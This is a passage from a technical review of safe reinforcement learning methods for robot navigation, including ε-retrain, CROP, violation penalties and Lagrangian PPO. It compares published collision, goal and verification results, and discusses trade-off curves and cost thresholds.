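Here $c$ depends on how much the policy changes, $k$ is the size of the largest advantage anywhere, and $k'$ is the size of the largest advantage on trips that start in retrain areas. Since $k'$ can't exceed $k$, the restarts never weaken the guarantee. If ε is 0.5 and $k'$ is 60% of $k$, the limit is 20% tighter. The guarantee applies to return, not collisions. Marzari and colleagues also note that the theory doesn't hold for most deep learning algorithms in practice.

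### Did the restarts help?

In Marzari and colleagues' navigation tests, the robot controlled its speeds continuously, and the reward included a small fixed penalty of 0.1 for collisions. With PPO, the restarts clearly improved both return and cost. With TRPO, they increased return and sped up learning, but the final cost was about the same, and slightly lower without the restarts.

They also added restarts to Lagrangian methods and measured how much of training the agent spent in violation of its constraint. The other tasks involved two simulated running robots with speed limits and a power grid:

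| Method | Navigation | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian PPO | 46% | 57% | 33% | 44% |
| Lagrangian PPO with ε-retrain | 44% | 4% | 0% | 59% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 64% | 51% | 17% | 58% |
| Lagrangian TRPO with ε-retrain | 56% | 25% | 0% | 79% |

In navigation, the gain was small. The restarts nearly eliminated violations for the running robots under PPO but increased them on the power grid, where the agent kept restarting in unstable conditions. The Lagrangian methods met their thresholds by the end of training both with and without restarts. In navigation, the policies trained with restarts also earned higher returns at a similar cost.

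Both ε-retrain and CROP assume that situations close to a collision are dangerous too. Marzari and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of ε-retrain. It fails on the power grid, where a small change in one input can have a large effect, so they set the box side to zero there and stored the exact observation. ε-retrain also requires a simulator that can start from a chosen situation, so it can't be used in the same way on a physical robot.

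Marzari later extended ε-retrain to DDQN, an algorithm that learns from random samples of stored experience. The first steps after a restart are the most useful, but random sampling could easily miss them in a large store, so the program keeps them separately and includes some in every update. This improved both reward and cost in the two tasks tested. Marzari also varied the box side, the merging threshold and the schedule for ε in navigation, with ten runs per setting, and found only small differences.

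Finally, Marzari and colleagues used formal verification to measure the share of each of three retrain areas in which a navigation policy would drive fast enough to collide. Policies trained with ε-retrain's restarts had a smaller unsafe share in 10 of 12 comparisons. With PPO, for example, the unsafe share of the third area fell from 0.59% to 0.22%, but with TRPO it rose from 0.8% to 1%. The comparison favours ε-retrain because the three areas came from its own training runs, so its policies may have been trained in the same situations the verifier tested.

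## What happened when hard-coded and learned properties were compared?

In 2023, Marchesini and colleagues compared a penalty based mainly on hard-coded properties with a plain collision penalty. Marzari and colleagues then compared hard-coded properties with those CROP learns from collisions, and a 2025 journal article extended that work. The learned properties performed better than the hard-coded ones, but the size of the difference depends heavily on a single result that nobody has explained.

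### The violation penalty against a collision penalty

Marchesini and colleagues trained four versions of PPO, with ten runs each:

- plain PPO, with no safety term
- PPO with a fixed penalty for each collision
- PPO with the violation value as the penalty
- Lagrangian PPO, with a cost threshold taken from the collision-penalty version

The violation version used hard-coded rules, but it also generated one extra property whenever the robot collided.

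The first experiments used rooms where a collision ends the episode. They tested both PPO and a dueling double deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Robots trained with the violation penalty reached about as many goals as those trained with the alternatives, or more. PPO did better than the Q-network, so the later experiments, in rooms where the robot can drive through obstacles, used only PPO.

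In those rooms, plain PPO reached more goals than the safety-trained versions but also had more collisions. The violation penalty matched or beat the collision penalty on both goals reached and collisions. Its clearest advantage was a lower final violation value, by about 2.2 percentage points in one room and 4.6 in the other. Marchesini and colleagues convert these gaps into 1,320 and 2,760 fewer unsafe decisions. Those figures imply 60,000 sampled points, so these are decisions the policy would make at random points in the property regions, not moves the robot made.

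They then took the best policy from each training run to the suite's unseen test room. Success is the number of goals reached and cost is the number of collisions:

| Training method | Success | Cost | Violation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 63.7 ± 11.3 |
| Collision penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 29.2 ± 9.5 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 18.8 ± 1.7 |
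| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 19.5 ± 0.9 |

Training with the violation penalty gave better results on every measure than training with the collision penalty, with more goals reached and 30% fewer collisions. Lagrangian PPO collided about as often as the violation-penalty version but reached only a third as many goals.

### What formal verification found

The violation values in the test room are estimated from samples. Marchesini and colleagues also ran the verification tool ProVe on the trained policies, using the three main hard-coded rules. Each cell below gives two shares of a region, the first for policies trained among fixed obstacles and the second for policies trained among moving ones.

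| Rule | Plain PPO | Collision penalty | Violation penalty | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in front | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.19, 0.08 |
| Obstacle on the left | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.04 | 0.46, 0.05 | 0.43, 0.11 |
| Obstacle on the right | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.08 | 0.42, 0.04 | 0.55, 0.18 |
| Sum | 1.24, 1.00 | 1.21, 0.44 | 1.11, 0.31 | 1.17, 0.37 |

The violation penalty had the lowest sum in both rooms. (The published sum for Lagrangian PPO among fixed obstacles is 1.21, but the three entries add up to 1.17. The violation penalty is lowest either way.)

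Among fixed obstacles, the methods' summed scores on the rules differed little. Plain PPO, which had no safety training, scored 1.24, and the best method scored 1.11. Among moving obstacles, every form of safety training cut the sum by more than half, mostly by lowering the scores on the left and right rules. Lagrangian PPO did best on the forward rule in both rooms, although it reached the fewest goals.

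### Early evidence on generated properties

In one of two smaller experiments in the same study, Marchesini and colleagues gave every input, including the goal's distance and heading, an interval of the same fixed size, so each rule applied only when the goal was in roughly one place. This version did worse than the one whose rules covered every goal position, but still better than the collision penalty. CROP's learned boxes also appear to restrict the goal position, so they may lose some performance for the same reason.

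The other experiment used a simulated drone from a standard safety benchmark. Rules for a flying drone are hard to write by hand, so the program relied entirely on properties it generated after each unsafe event. Each property used a fixed box size of 0.05 and forbade actions close to the one that had caused the event. The violation penalty again gave the best balance of reward and cost, while Lagrangian PPO had difficulty keeping the cost under its threshold of 20. This was an early sign that generated properties could work without hard-coded ones, but the experiment did not include a hard-coded version for comparison.

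### CROP against hard-coded rules

In the CROP experiments, Marzari and colleagues compared CROP with hard-coded rules, a collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO, but left out plain PPO. They again ran each method ten times, in rooms where the robot could pass through obstacles. The hard-coded version had five rules for fixed obstacles, and extra rules for the robot's back when obstacles moved. For each random seed, every method faced the same obstacle movements during training.

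Among fixed obstacles, CROP reached the most goals during training and had the fewest collisions. Among moving obstacles, it did at least as well as the other methods. Lagrangian PPO stayed within its thresholds (5 for fixed obstacles and 12 for moving ones) but reached the fewest goals.

The gap in violation value between learned and hard-coded properties was much smaller among fixed obstacles than among moving ones. Among fixed obstacles, CROP, which learns its properties, finished 0.09 percentage points below the hard-coded rules and 5.87 points below the collision penalty. Among moving obstacles, the reported gaps are 5.60 and 2.00 points. If Marzari and colleagues list the methods in the same order both times, the 5.60-point gap is the one over hard-coded rules, which would fit their argument that hand-written rules cope badly with moving obstacles.

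They describe the largest gap as 11,740 fewer collisions. As in the earlier study, this figure is a percentage multiplied by the number of sampled points, here 200,000, not a count of crashes.

CROP also used many more properties than the hard-coded version to calculate its penalties. Its number of properties tended to rise towards the end of training, while the hard-coded number stayed constant. Marzari and colleagues conclude that CROP was finding borderline situations that a person would struggle to anticipate.

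### Rule by rule

To check the finished policies, Marzari and colleagues verified all of them on the same five hard-coded rules. Two of these cover turning while rolling forward. The first number in each cell is again for fixed obstacles and the second for moving ones:

| Forbidden move | CROP | Hard-coded rules | Collision penalty | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.40, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.29 |
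| Right | 0.38, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.41 | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.34, 0.38 |
| Left | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.35, 0.39 | 0.63, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.43 |
| Forward and right | 0.35, 0.36 | 0.39, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.49 | 0.57, 0.49 |
| Forward and left | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.56, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.44 |
| Sum | 1.74, 1.66 | 1.89, 1.83 | 2.58, 2.17 | 2.22, 2.03 |

These figures are more likely to be shares, as in the earlier study, than percentages, as stated in the published caption. A value of 0.40 would then mean 40% of the region. If the figures were percentages, every policy would be remarkably safe. The ranking is the same either way.

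CROP had the lowest sum in both rooms, followed by the hard-coded rules. But hard-coded training did better than CROP on the plain left and right rules in both rooms. CROP's lead came from the other three rules, which all involve driving forward.

This pattern may reflect how CROP gets its properties. The robot's list of moves suggests that the plain left and right moves are turns on the spot. If so, they hardly change the robot's position and would seldom make it hit a fixed obstacle, so CROP would seldom create a property against them. A hard-coded rule penalizes such a turn whether or not it has ever caused a collision.

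The hard-coded version did worse on the other three rules, which is more surprising because its penalty came from hard-coded rules of this kind, while CROP's came from boxes around its own collisions. Training on a rule evidently doesn't guarantee the best score on it. One possible reason is that the policy can avoid the penalty by staying away from obstacles, without changing what it would do right beside one.

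### The unexplained cost of 84.9

Marzari and colleagues then tested the policies in an unseen room:

| Training method | Success | Cost | Violation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
| Hard-coded rules | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 | 79.7 ± 30.7 |
| Collision penalty | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.5 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 | 1.8 ± 1.3 |

The policies trained with hard-coded rules reached almost as many goals as those trained with CROP, but had 47 times the cost. The earlier results didn't suggest this. Among fixed obstacles, the hard-coded policies' violation value during training was within a tenth of a percentage point of CROP's, and they came second in formal verification in both rooms. Marzari and colleagues compare CROP with the collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO when they discuss the test, but don't mention the hard-coded result.

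Most of the ten policies must have collided often, because one disastrous run can't account for the average cost of 84.9. If the other nine policies had avoided collisions altogether, that run would have needed a cost of 849, and the standard deviation would have been about 255 instead of 28.6.

A misplaced decimal point is also unlikely, because the violation value in the same row is just as extreme. The whole row could still come from a different test procedure or a different way of counting.

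If the figure is correct, the most likely cause is that the hard-coded rules did not cover some situations. Marchesini and colleagues covered such situations by generating a property at each collision, and their violation version had the lowest cost in the unseen room. The description of the hard-coded method in the CROP experiments does not include generated properties. An unseen room with new shapes and both fixed and moving obstacles could produce many situations outside the rules.

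Gaps in the hard-coded rules might explain why they add little to safety, but they don't easily explain why the robot did so much worse than one with a simple fixed collision penalty. The robot with the penalty had no rules at all, and its cost in the unseen room was only 2.4. Gaps should also have led to many collisions during training, but Marzari and colleagues report no training failure on a similar scale.

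These robots reached 8.2 goals on average, so they can't have spent most of their time stuck against an obstacle, which would also build up a high cost. They must have kept reaching goals while colliding on the way, as a policy would if it had learned to drive through obstacles. Recordings of their routes would show whether that happened.

### Why the scores differ between the two studies

It is tempting to compare the cost of 17.9 for the violation penalty in the first study with CROP's 1.8 and conclude that learned properties made the robot ten times safer. But the collision penalty improved by about the same factor, from 25.5 to 2.4, and Lagrangian PPO went from 18.2 to 2.1. Neither method uses learned properties, so most of the drop must come from changes in the set-up:

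| Feature | Marchesini and colleagues | Marzari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Laser readings | 11 | 21, around the full circle |
| Hard-coded method | Hand-written rules plus one generated property | Five hand-written rules, plus rules for the back among moving obstacles |
| Lagrangian threshold | Average cost with the collision penalty | 5 and 12, from the average cost of the penalty methods |
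| Rules used for verification | Three | Five |
| Plain PPO included | Yes | No |

The wider view, which Marzari and colleagues added to cope with moving obstacles, is the most obvious reason for the lower costs. No experiment varied only the number of lasers, so the size of its effect is unknown.

The verified sums are not comparable either, because adding two rules raises the total even if the policy is the same. On the three rules that both studies used, the collision penalty scored 1.21 among fixed obstacles in the first study and 1.45 in the second, but its cost in the unseen room was much lower in the second. With more lasers, the property regions also have more dimensions and describe different sets of situations, so a rule with the same wording tests something different.

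The hard-coded method's cost rose from 17.9 to 84.9, while the costs of the other two methods fell by roughly 90%. The hard-coded method had also lost its generated property, so its two results are less comparable than those of the other methods.

### The 2025 experiments

The latest evidence comes from a journal article that Marzari and colleagues published in September 2025. Marzari's thesis describes the article's experiments in detail. The robot has 22 laser readings, and the two additional baselines are RCPO and P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization). P3O scales its penalty by the gap between the estimated cost and the threshold.

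One experiment compares learned and hard-coded properties more cleanly than either of the 2023 studies. Marzari wrote 15 rules by hand, three times as many as the CROP experiments had used among fixed obstacles. PPO then trained in the room with fixed obstacles in three ways: with CROP, with hand-written rules alone, and with hand-written rules plus one property generated at each collision (the method of Marchesini and colleagues). CROP reached the most goals and ended training with the fewest collisions.

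The robot, the room and the training algorithm were the same in all three versions, so the difference came from the properties. The result supports the 2023 finding that CROP does better than hard-coded rules during training, and shows that CROP's advantage doesn't depend on comparing it with only five rules. But the comparison covers only fixed obstacles, and Marzari reports no test of these policies in an unseen room. The remaining experiments leave out hard-coded training. In a 2025 overview, Marzari and colleagues also plot training results for CROP and the four other methods, but not for a hard-coded version.

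Against those four methods, CROP again reached the most goals among fixed obstacles. Lagrangian PPO, RCPO and P3O stayed under the cost threshold but did not learn to navigate well. The thesis is inconsistent about collisions. One passage credits CROP with a significantly lower cost at the end of training, while another says that all the methods ended with a similar average cost. Marzari uses the second point to argue that cost alone can't show how safe a policy is, because the violation values still differed. The table shows how many percentage points lower CROP's violation value was:

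| Compared with | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| RCPO | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| P3O | 3.6 | 0.3 |

Interpreting these gaps requires some caution because the program calculated each method's violation value on properties generated from that method's own collisions, so the methods were not all tested on the same properties.

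Formal verification did use the same rules for every method. Marzari verified the best policy from each method on three hand-written rules. The results are percentages, with fixed obstacles first and moving obstacles second:

| Rule | CROP | Collision penalty | RCPO | Lagrangian PPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in front | 1.12, 0.04 | 2.1, 0.05 | 1.7, 0.34 | 1.83, 0.134 | 1.26, 0.02 |
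| Obstacle on the right | 1.81, 0.01 | 6.0, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.03 | 0.5, 0.005 | 0.67, 0.06 |
| Obstacle on the left | 0.1, 0.03 | 0.7, 0.21 | 0.89, 0.12 | 0.9, 0.35 | 1.4, 0.17 |
| Mean | 1.01, 0.03 | 2.93, 0.10 | 1.14, 0.16 | 1.08, 0.16 | 1.10, 0.08 |

The values are far lower than in 2023, but the policies aren't necessarily safer. Marzari used the boxes that CROP collected to make the property regions smaller, and notes that this is why the results differ from earlier publications.

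CROP had the lowest mean in both rooms. In the room with fixed obstacles, however, it led Lagrangian PPO by only 0.07 percentage points, and it did worse than RCPO, Lagrangian PPO and P3O on the rule for obstacles on the right. Marzari found that the Lagrangian policy stayed in place in that situation, which avoids breaking the rule against turning right but also keeps the robot from reaching many goals.

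### Does the new work confirm the 2023 ranking?

The thesis also reports results from the unseen room, where CROP has the most goals and the lowest cost, as in 2023. But all 18 averages and standard deviations for CROP, the collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO match the 2023 figures to the last decimal. New training runs would almost never reproduce them all. Although the thesis describes a robot with 22 laser readings instead of 21, these are almost certainly the original results, so they can't count as a second confirmation of the ranking.

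RCPO reached 4.9 goals with a cost of 2.1, and P3O reached 6.3 goals with a cost of 2.3. Both reached more goals than Lagrangian PPO but fewer than CROP or the collision-penalty method. All five methods had costs between 1.8 and 2.4, so they differed much more in how many goals they reached than in how often they collided.

The table has no row for hard-coded rules, so the cost of 84.9 remains the only published result for hard-coded rules alone in the unseen room, and it has not been explained. The 2025 work supports CROP's lead over hard-coded rules in training, but not the very large gap in the 2023 test.

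Marzari also tested CROP on three standard benchmarks outside mapless navigation, with a simulated ball, a car and a running robot. CROP gave the best balance of reward and cost on these tasks, while Lagrangian PPO's results were close to those of the collision penalty and it sometimes had trouble staying within its threshold. These experiments had no hard-coded version either.

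## When does avoiding collisions cost return, and how can the exchange be compared?

Plain PPO reached more goals than any safety-trained policy in the unseen room of the first 2023 study, but it also collided far more often. These results suggest that safer policies reach fewer goals, but how many fewer depends partly on what the simulator does when the robot hits something.

### When the robot can drive through obstacles

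In Marchesini and colleagues' test room, the robot could take a shortcut through obstacles. *CRAX* shows the same shortcut in a newer simulator. In its Point Goal task, a small rolling robot drives to one goal after another. At the easiest level, the robot can pass through all 12 hazards, and the cost rises as it gets closer to the centre of one. In a sample episode, plain PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, which optimizes reward while cost is within the threshold and otherwise reduces cost, went around most of the hazards and still reached 31.

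The price of safety can also disappear. The table shows average results over ten training runs, with a cost threshold of 25 for the two constrained methods. FOCOPS is a method that limits how far each update can move the policy while keeping expected cost within a bound. Each cell gives reward, then cost:

| Level | Pass-through hazards | Solid hazards | Plain PPO | Lagrangian PPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
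| 1 | 12 | 0 | 36.6, 100.4 | 34.3, 24.9 | 37.2, 25.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 30.0, 97.3 | 16.7, 7.3 | 73.3, 24.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 25.7, 192.7 | 7.0, 18.8 | 63.6, 26.6 |

At level 1, FOCOPS earned slightly more reward than plain PPO, with a quarter of the cost. With solid hazards, it earned more than twice as much as plain PPO. Bumping into a solid hazard wastes time, which gives the robot a reason to be careful, but this can't fully explain the higher reward, because Lagrangian PPO faced the same hazards and earned much less than plain PPO. A high reward at level 2 also didn't require caution, since another version of PPO, which receives its remaining cost allowance as an extra input, earned 61.3 there with a cost of 126.9.

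More likely, plain PPO was some way below the best reward available. Even at level 1, changing an ordinary training setting helped: narrowing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised Lagrangian PPO's reward from 33.9 to 37.2, with the cost still just under 25. The best achievable return can therefore be higher than an unconstrained policy's score, so the gap between that score and a safe policy's is only a rough measure of the return lost to safety.

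### When a collision ends the episode

If a collision ends the episode, every trip has one of three outcomes. The robot arrives, collides, or does neither before time runs out. In percentages of trips,

$$\text{success} = 100 - \text{collisions} - \text{neither}$$

Caution therefore raises success whenever it prevents more collisions than it causes stalled trips.

He and colleagues tested this on their simulated TurtleBot3 by varying the share of episodes that their CVaR constraint covers, from the worst 90% ($\alpha = 0.1$) to the worst 10% ($\alpha = 0.9$). For the same threshold, covering a smaller share is stricter, because the average cost of the worst 10% is at least as high as that of the worst 90%.

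An earlier experiment had a less favourable result. In *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated car with a lidar to reach a goal among fixed rectangular obstacles. When the car was within half a metre of an obstacle, the cost was its speed, so slowing down reduced the cost of passing close by. They compared plain PPO with Lagrangian PPO.

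| Policy | Arrived | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, worst 90% | 86.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| He and colleagues, worst 50% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| He and colleagues, worst 10% | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Angulo and colleagues, plain PPO | 96.25% | 3.75% | 0.0% |
| Angulo and colleagues, Lagrangian PPO | 94.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

For the TurtleBot3, the strictest setting raised success by 12.3 percentage points, 10.3 from fewer collisions and 2.0 from fewer stalled trips. He and colleagues conclude that avoiding the worst cases and completing the task are "aligned objectives" in robot navigation. Part of this alignment follows from how trips are counted, because when almost every failed trip is a crash, preventing crashes must raise success unless the robot stalls instead. Success also doesn't reflect travel time, so a long detour counts as much as a direct route if the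 robot arrives within 300 steps.

The sample was also small. With five training runs and ten routes, 12.3 points is about six of the 50 trips. All five runs at the middle setting scored exactly 90%, so each may have failed on the same difficult route.

In the car experiment, caution slightly reduced success. The percentages are all multiples of 0.25, which would fit a test of 400 tasks. If so, Lagrangian PPO had one fewer collision and seven fewer arrivals. Angulo and colleagues explain that the car sometimes stopped abruptly instead of hitting an obstacle. On successful trips it also kept more clearance, averaging 0.67 metres compared with 0.61. They conclude that the constraint made driving safer without sacrificing performance. The loss was small, but so was the reduction in collisions. Because the constraint targeted speed near obstacles, its main benefit may have been that the car passed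 them more slowly, which none of the three test measures would show.

### Dominance

Some policies can be compared without judging how bad a collision is. One policy dominates another if it reaches the goal at least as often and collides no more often, and is better on at least one of these measures. Nobody who wants more successes and fewer collisions would choose the dominated policy.

In Marchesini and colleagues' test room, the violation penalty gave 7.7 goals at a cost of 17.9. It dominates both the collision penalty (6.4 goals, cost 25.5) and Lagrangian PPO (2.5 goals, cost 18.2) because it gave more goals at a lower cost. Plain PPO reached more goals (10.0) but at a higher cost (52.0), so neither it nor the violation penalty dominates the other.

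In Marzari and colleagues' test, CROP dominates all three alternatives, with a higher return (8.8) and a lower cost (1.8) than each of them. The collision penalty (return 8.4, cost 2.4) dominates hard-coded rules (8.2 and 84.9) but not Lagrangian PPO (4.0 and 2.1), which had a slightly lower cost. The test didn't include plain PPO, so it can't show how many goals the robot gave up for safety.

These pairs are averages over ten runs, and some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. CROP reached 0.4 more goals than the collision penalty (standard error about 0.5), and its cost was 0.6 units lower (standard error about 0.3). The violation penalty's lead over the collision penalty is more certain, at more than two standard errors on both measures. The violation penalty's cost was only 0.3 units lower than Lagrangian PPO's, which could easily be noise, but it reached three times as many goals.

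### The exchange rate between goals and collisions

Choosing between plain PPO and the violation penalty requires a price. Let $w$ be the number of goals that one unit of cost is worth, and score each policy as its goals minus $w$ times its cost. Plain PPO scores higher when

$$10.0 - 52.0\,w > 7.7 - 17.9\,w$$

which simplifies to

$$w < \frac{10.0 - 7.7}{52.0 - 17.9} = \frac{2.3}{34.1} \approx 0.067$$

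Plain PPO is the better choice only if a unit of cost matters less than about one fifteenth of a goal. Given the spread between training runs, the break-even price could plausibly be anywhere from 0.057 to 0.078. The table gives each policy's score at three prices:

| Price of one unit of cost | Plain PPO | Collision penalty | Violation penalty | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 goals | 8.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
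| 0.067 goals | 6.5 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 goals | −0.4 | 1.3 | 4.1 | −1.1 |

The two dominated methods never rank first. For a real robot among people or fragile objects, fifteen collisions are surely worse than one missed delivery, so the violation penalty is easily the best choice.

The exchange rate is per unit of cost, which may differ from the rate per crash. If driving through one obstacle added six units, as in the earlier example of the two routes, the break-even rate would be 0.4 goals per obstacle. With a fixed rate, the fiftieth collision also counts the same as the first, which would be wrong for a robot that breaks on first impact.

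### Why one point per method is weak evidence

Most safe training methods have a setting that trades return against cost, such as a penalty weight or a cost threshold. A single trained version shows how the method performs at only one value of that setting. If the violation penalty outperforms a collision penalty at one weight, a collision penalty with a different weight might still match it.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) present a method of the same name with a setting called the safety bias, $\beta$. Each update must achieve at least a fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction possible in one step. Within that limit, it can also increase reward. They tested two versions on Safety-Gymnasium's Point Goal task, one that estimates advantages from recorded returns alone and one that also uses critics. "Safe reward" is the average return when episodes with a violation count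 as zero.

| Version | Safety bias | Safe reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded returns | 0.75 | 1.6 | 68% |
| Critics | 0.75 | 5.0 | 51% |
| Critics | 0.80 | 1.7 | 69% |

With the same safety bias, one version is safer and the other gets three times the return, so they look like quite different methods. Raising the bias by 0.05 in the version with critics makes their results almost identical.

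Settings unrelated to safety can also change how methods rank. In a task from *CRAX* where the robot pushes a block to a goal, Lagrangian PPO earned a return of 25.3 with a clipping range of 0.3 and 81.2 with a range of 0.1. Its cost was just under 25 both times. FOCOPS, which doesn't use clipping, earned 50.3 at a similar cost. The clipping range therefore determined whether Lagrangian PPO ranked well below or well above FOCOPS, yet a safety comparison might not report that setting.

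### Tracing a curve

A better comparison trains each method at several settings:

1. Choose about five thresholds or penalty weights for each method, spread widely enough to produce both low and high costs.
2. Train every version several times, with equal effort spent on tuning the ordinary settings.
3. Test all the policies in the same room, and plot average success against the cost measured there.
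4. Remove the dominated points and compare the remaining curves at equal cost.

If one method's return curve is higher at every cost, that method is better however heavily collisions are penalized. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much cost is acceptable.

Two policies are enough to define a simple trade-off curve, because an operator can use one on some trips and the other on the rest. Using plain PPO for 22% of episodes and the violation-penalty policy for the others would average 8.2 goals at a cost of 25.5. The collision-penalty policy reached only 6.4 goals at that cost, well below the mixture.

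*CRAX* includes a three-point version of such a curve for Lagrangian PPO, with cost thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. The policies adapted to the threshold in all eight tasks. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than raising it from 25 to 35 gained. The exchange rate therefore changes along the curve, and each further reduction in cost loses more reward.

Plotting a trade-off curve requires many training runs. *CRAX* trained every method 20 times and measured how the uncertainty shrank with more runs. The 95% confidence interval was ±40% of the mean with three runs and ±22% with five. With ten runs, it was around ±5% for Point Goal but still around ±30% for the block-pushing task. A curve with five settings and ten runs per setting takes 50 runs for each method. PPO took 13 minutes per run on the benchmark's robot-arm task with one high-end graphics card, so 50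 runs at that speed would take about 11 hours.

### The Lagrangian threshold in the 2023 studies

Marchesini et al. and Marzari et al. both set Lagrangian PPO's cost threshold to the average cost of penalty methods to make the comparison fair. This is sound because, if two methods have the same cost, the one that reaches more goals is better, and nobody has to decide how many goals a collision is worth.

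However, methods with matching costs in training may have different costs in another room. In the first study's test room, Lagrangian PPO had a cost of 18.2 and the collision penalty 25.5, so they were no longer being compared at equal cost, as the threshold had intended. By chance, Lagrangian PPO nearly matched the violation penalty's cost there, and it came close to the collision penalty's cost in the CROP test. Both times, it reached fewer than half as many goals as the penalty method with the similar cost. The Lagrangian versions in these studies were clearly worse at those costs.

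The choice of threshold still favours the penalty methods. A penalty method settles at whatever cost its weight produces, and the Lagrangian method then has to work at that cost, so the experiment can't show whether it would do better with a looser threshold. This is a serious possibility, because in *CRAX* Lagrangian PPO lost reward fastest when the threshold was tight.

The methods also optimize different objectives. A penalty method is rewarded for every collision it avoids, however few remain, while a Lagrangian method gets no further benefit from reducing cost once it meets its threshold. Giving credit for costs below the threshold therefore favors the penalty method for a reduction the Lagrangian method was not designed to make. Repeating the tests with half and double each threshold, and with several penalty weights, would show whether the ranking holds.

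### A threshold of 25, or of zero

Recent benchmarks still mostly compare methods at one threshold. *CRAX* uses a default cost threshold of 25 and gives a win to the method with the highest reward among those that stay below it. Across eight tasks at three difficulty levels, P3O won eight times and FOCOPS six. Lagrangian PPO won only twice but met the threshold in 96% of cases, more than any other method.

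With a strict cost cutoff, a method can lose a comparison over a negligible difference. On the easiest Point Goal level, FOCOPS had the highest reward, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the cutoff, so Lagrangian PPO won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Such near misses are common because constrained methods tend to finish close to their threshold.

The same benchmark shows an advantage of thresholds over fixed weights. PPO with a fixed penalty of one per unit of cost had a cost of 10.2 at the easiest Point Goal level, 50.2 at the next and 87.5 at the hardest. Lagrangian PPO kept the cost below 25 at all three levels, but its return was lower than that of fixed-penalty PPO at the two harder ones.

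Wagner and colleagues reject positive thresholds for dangerous tasks. They argue that no catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that using a positive threshold confuses the safety requirement with a training setting. They therefore gave all ten of their comparison methods a threshold of zero.

With a cost threshold of zero, a method can learn to avoid collisions by not attempting the task. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for the update with the highest reward that meets the threshold. If no permitted update meets it, CPO makes the one that reduces cost most. Suppose the only way to the goal is through a gap, and an untrained robot sometimes hits an obstacle on the far side. Entering the gap then raises the expected cost, so CPO makes the robot enter less often. Wagner and colleagues prove, for a small example of this kind, that CPO can never raise the chance of entering above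 its starting value, even though a completely safe route exists. SB-TRPO requires its updates to achieve only part of the possible cost reduction, so the robot can still learn the safe move beyond the gap.

They also ran four of the comparison methods with a threshold of 15. The table shows safe reward and the share of episodes without a violation on Safety-Gymnasium's Point Goal, where SB-TRPO had a safe reward of 1.6 and no violation in 68% of episodes.

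| Method | Threshold of 0 | Threshold of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.3, 86% | 0.29, 69% |
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | −2.2, 88% | 1.2, 66% |
| RCPO | −0.01, 85% | 1.0, 71% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.09, 79% | −0.18, 82% |

With a threshold of zero, all four methods were safer than SB-TRPO but earned almost no reward or negative reward. With a threshold of 15, three of them earned a positive safe reward, and RCPO was slightly safer than SB-TRPO but earned less, so neither dominates the other. The zero threshold accounts for much of SB-TRPO's lead on this task.

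Wagner and colleagues conclude instead that looser thresholds reduce safety without a matching gain in reward. Their results for a swimming robot with a speed limit support this, as raising RCPO's threshold from 0 to 15 cut the share of episodes without a violation from 67% to zero. They estimate that learning requires a cost of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the speed-limit tasks, so one positive threshold can't suit both.

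Safe reward builds in a trade-off between return and violations, because the robot loses the return from any episode with a violation but receives no further penalty. With a threshold of zero, FOCOPS violated the constraint in 66% of episodes on Point Goal, yet its safe reward of 2.2 was higher than SB-TRPO's because its returns in the remaining episodes were high. Wagner and colleagues avoid ranking such a policy first by also requiring at least half of all episodes to be free of violations.

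Varying SB-TRPO's safety bias from 0.6 to 0.9 traced a curve of reward against safety. Reward fell almost in a straight line as safety rose, and the comparison methods mostly did worse than the line. But the main comparison tested each of those methods at only one threshold, zero. Curves for RCPO and C-TRPO at several thresholds between 0 and 15 would be a fairer test, because both came close to SB-TRPO at 15.

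## What can a comparison of hard-coded and learned metrics establish?

The 2023 experiments can show fairly directly which training signal leaves the robot with fewer collisions when the reward, robot, room and amount of training are the same. A collision count doesn't depend on anyone's safety rules, so it applies to all the methods in the same way.

It is harder to show that learned properties *measure* safety better than hard-coded ones, because the violation value was both a training signal and a measure of the result, and the properties used to compute it differed between methods.

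### Which comparisons change only one thing?

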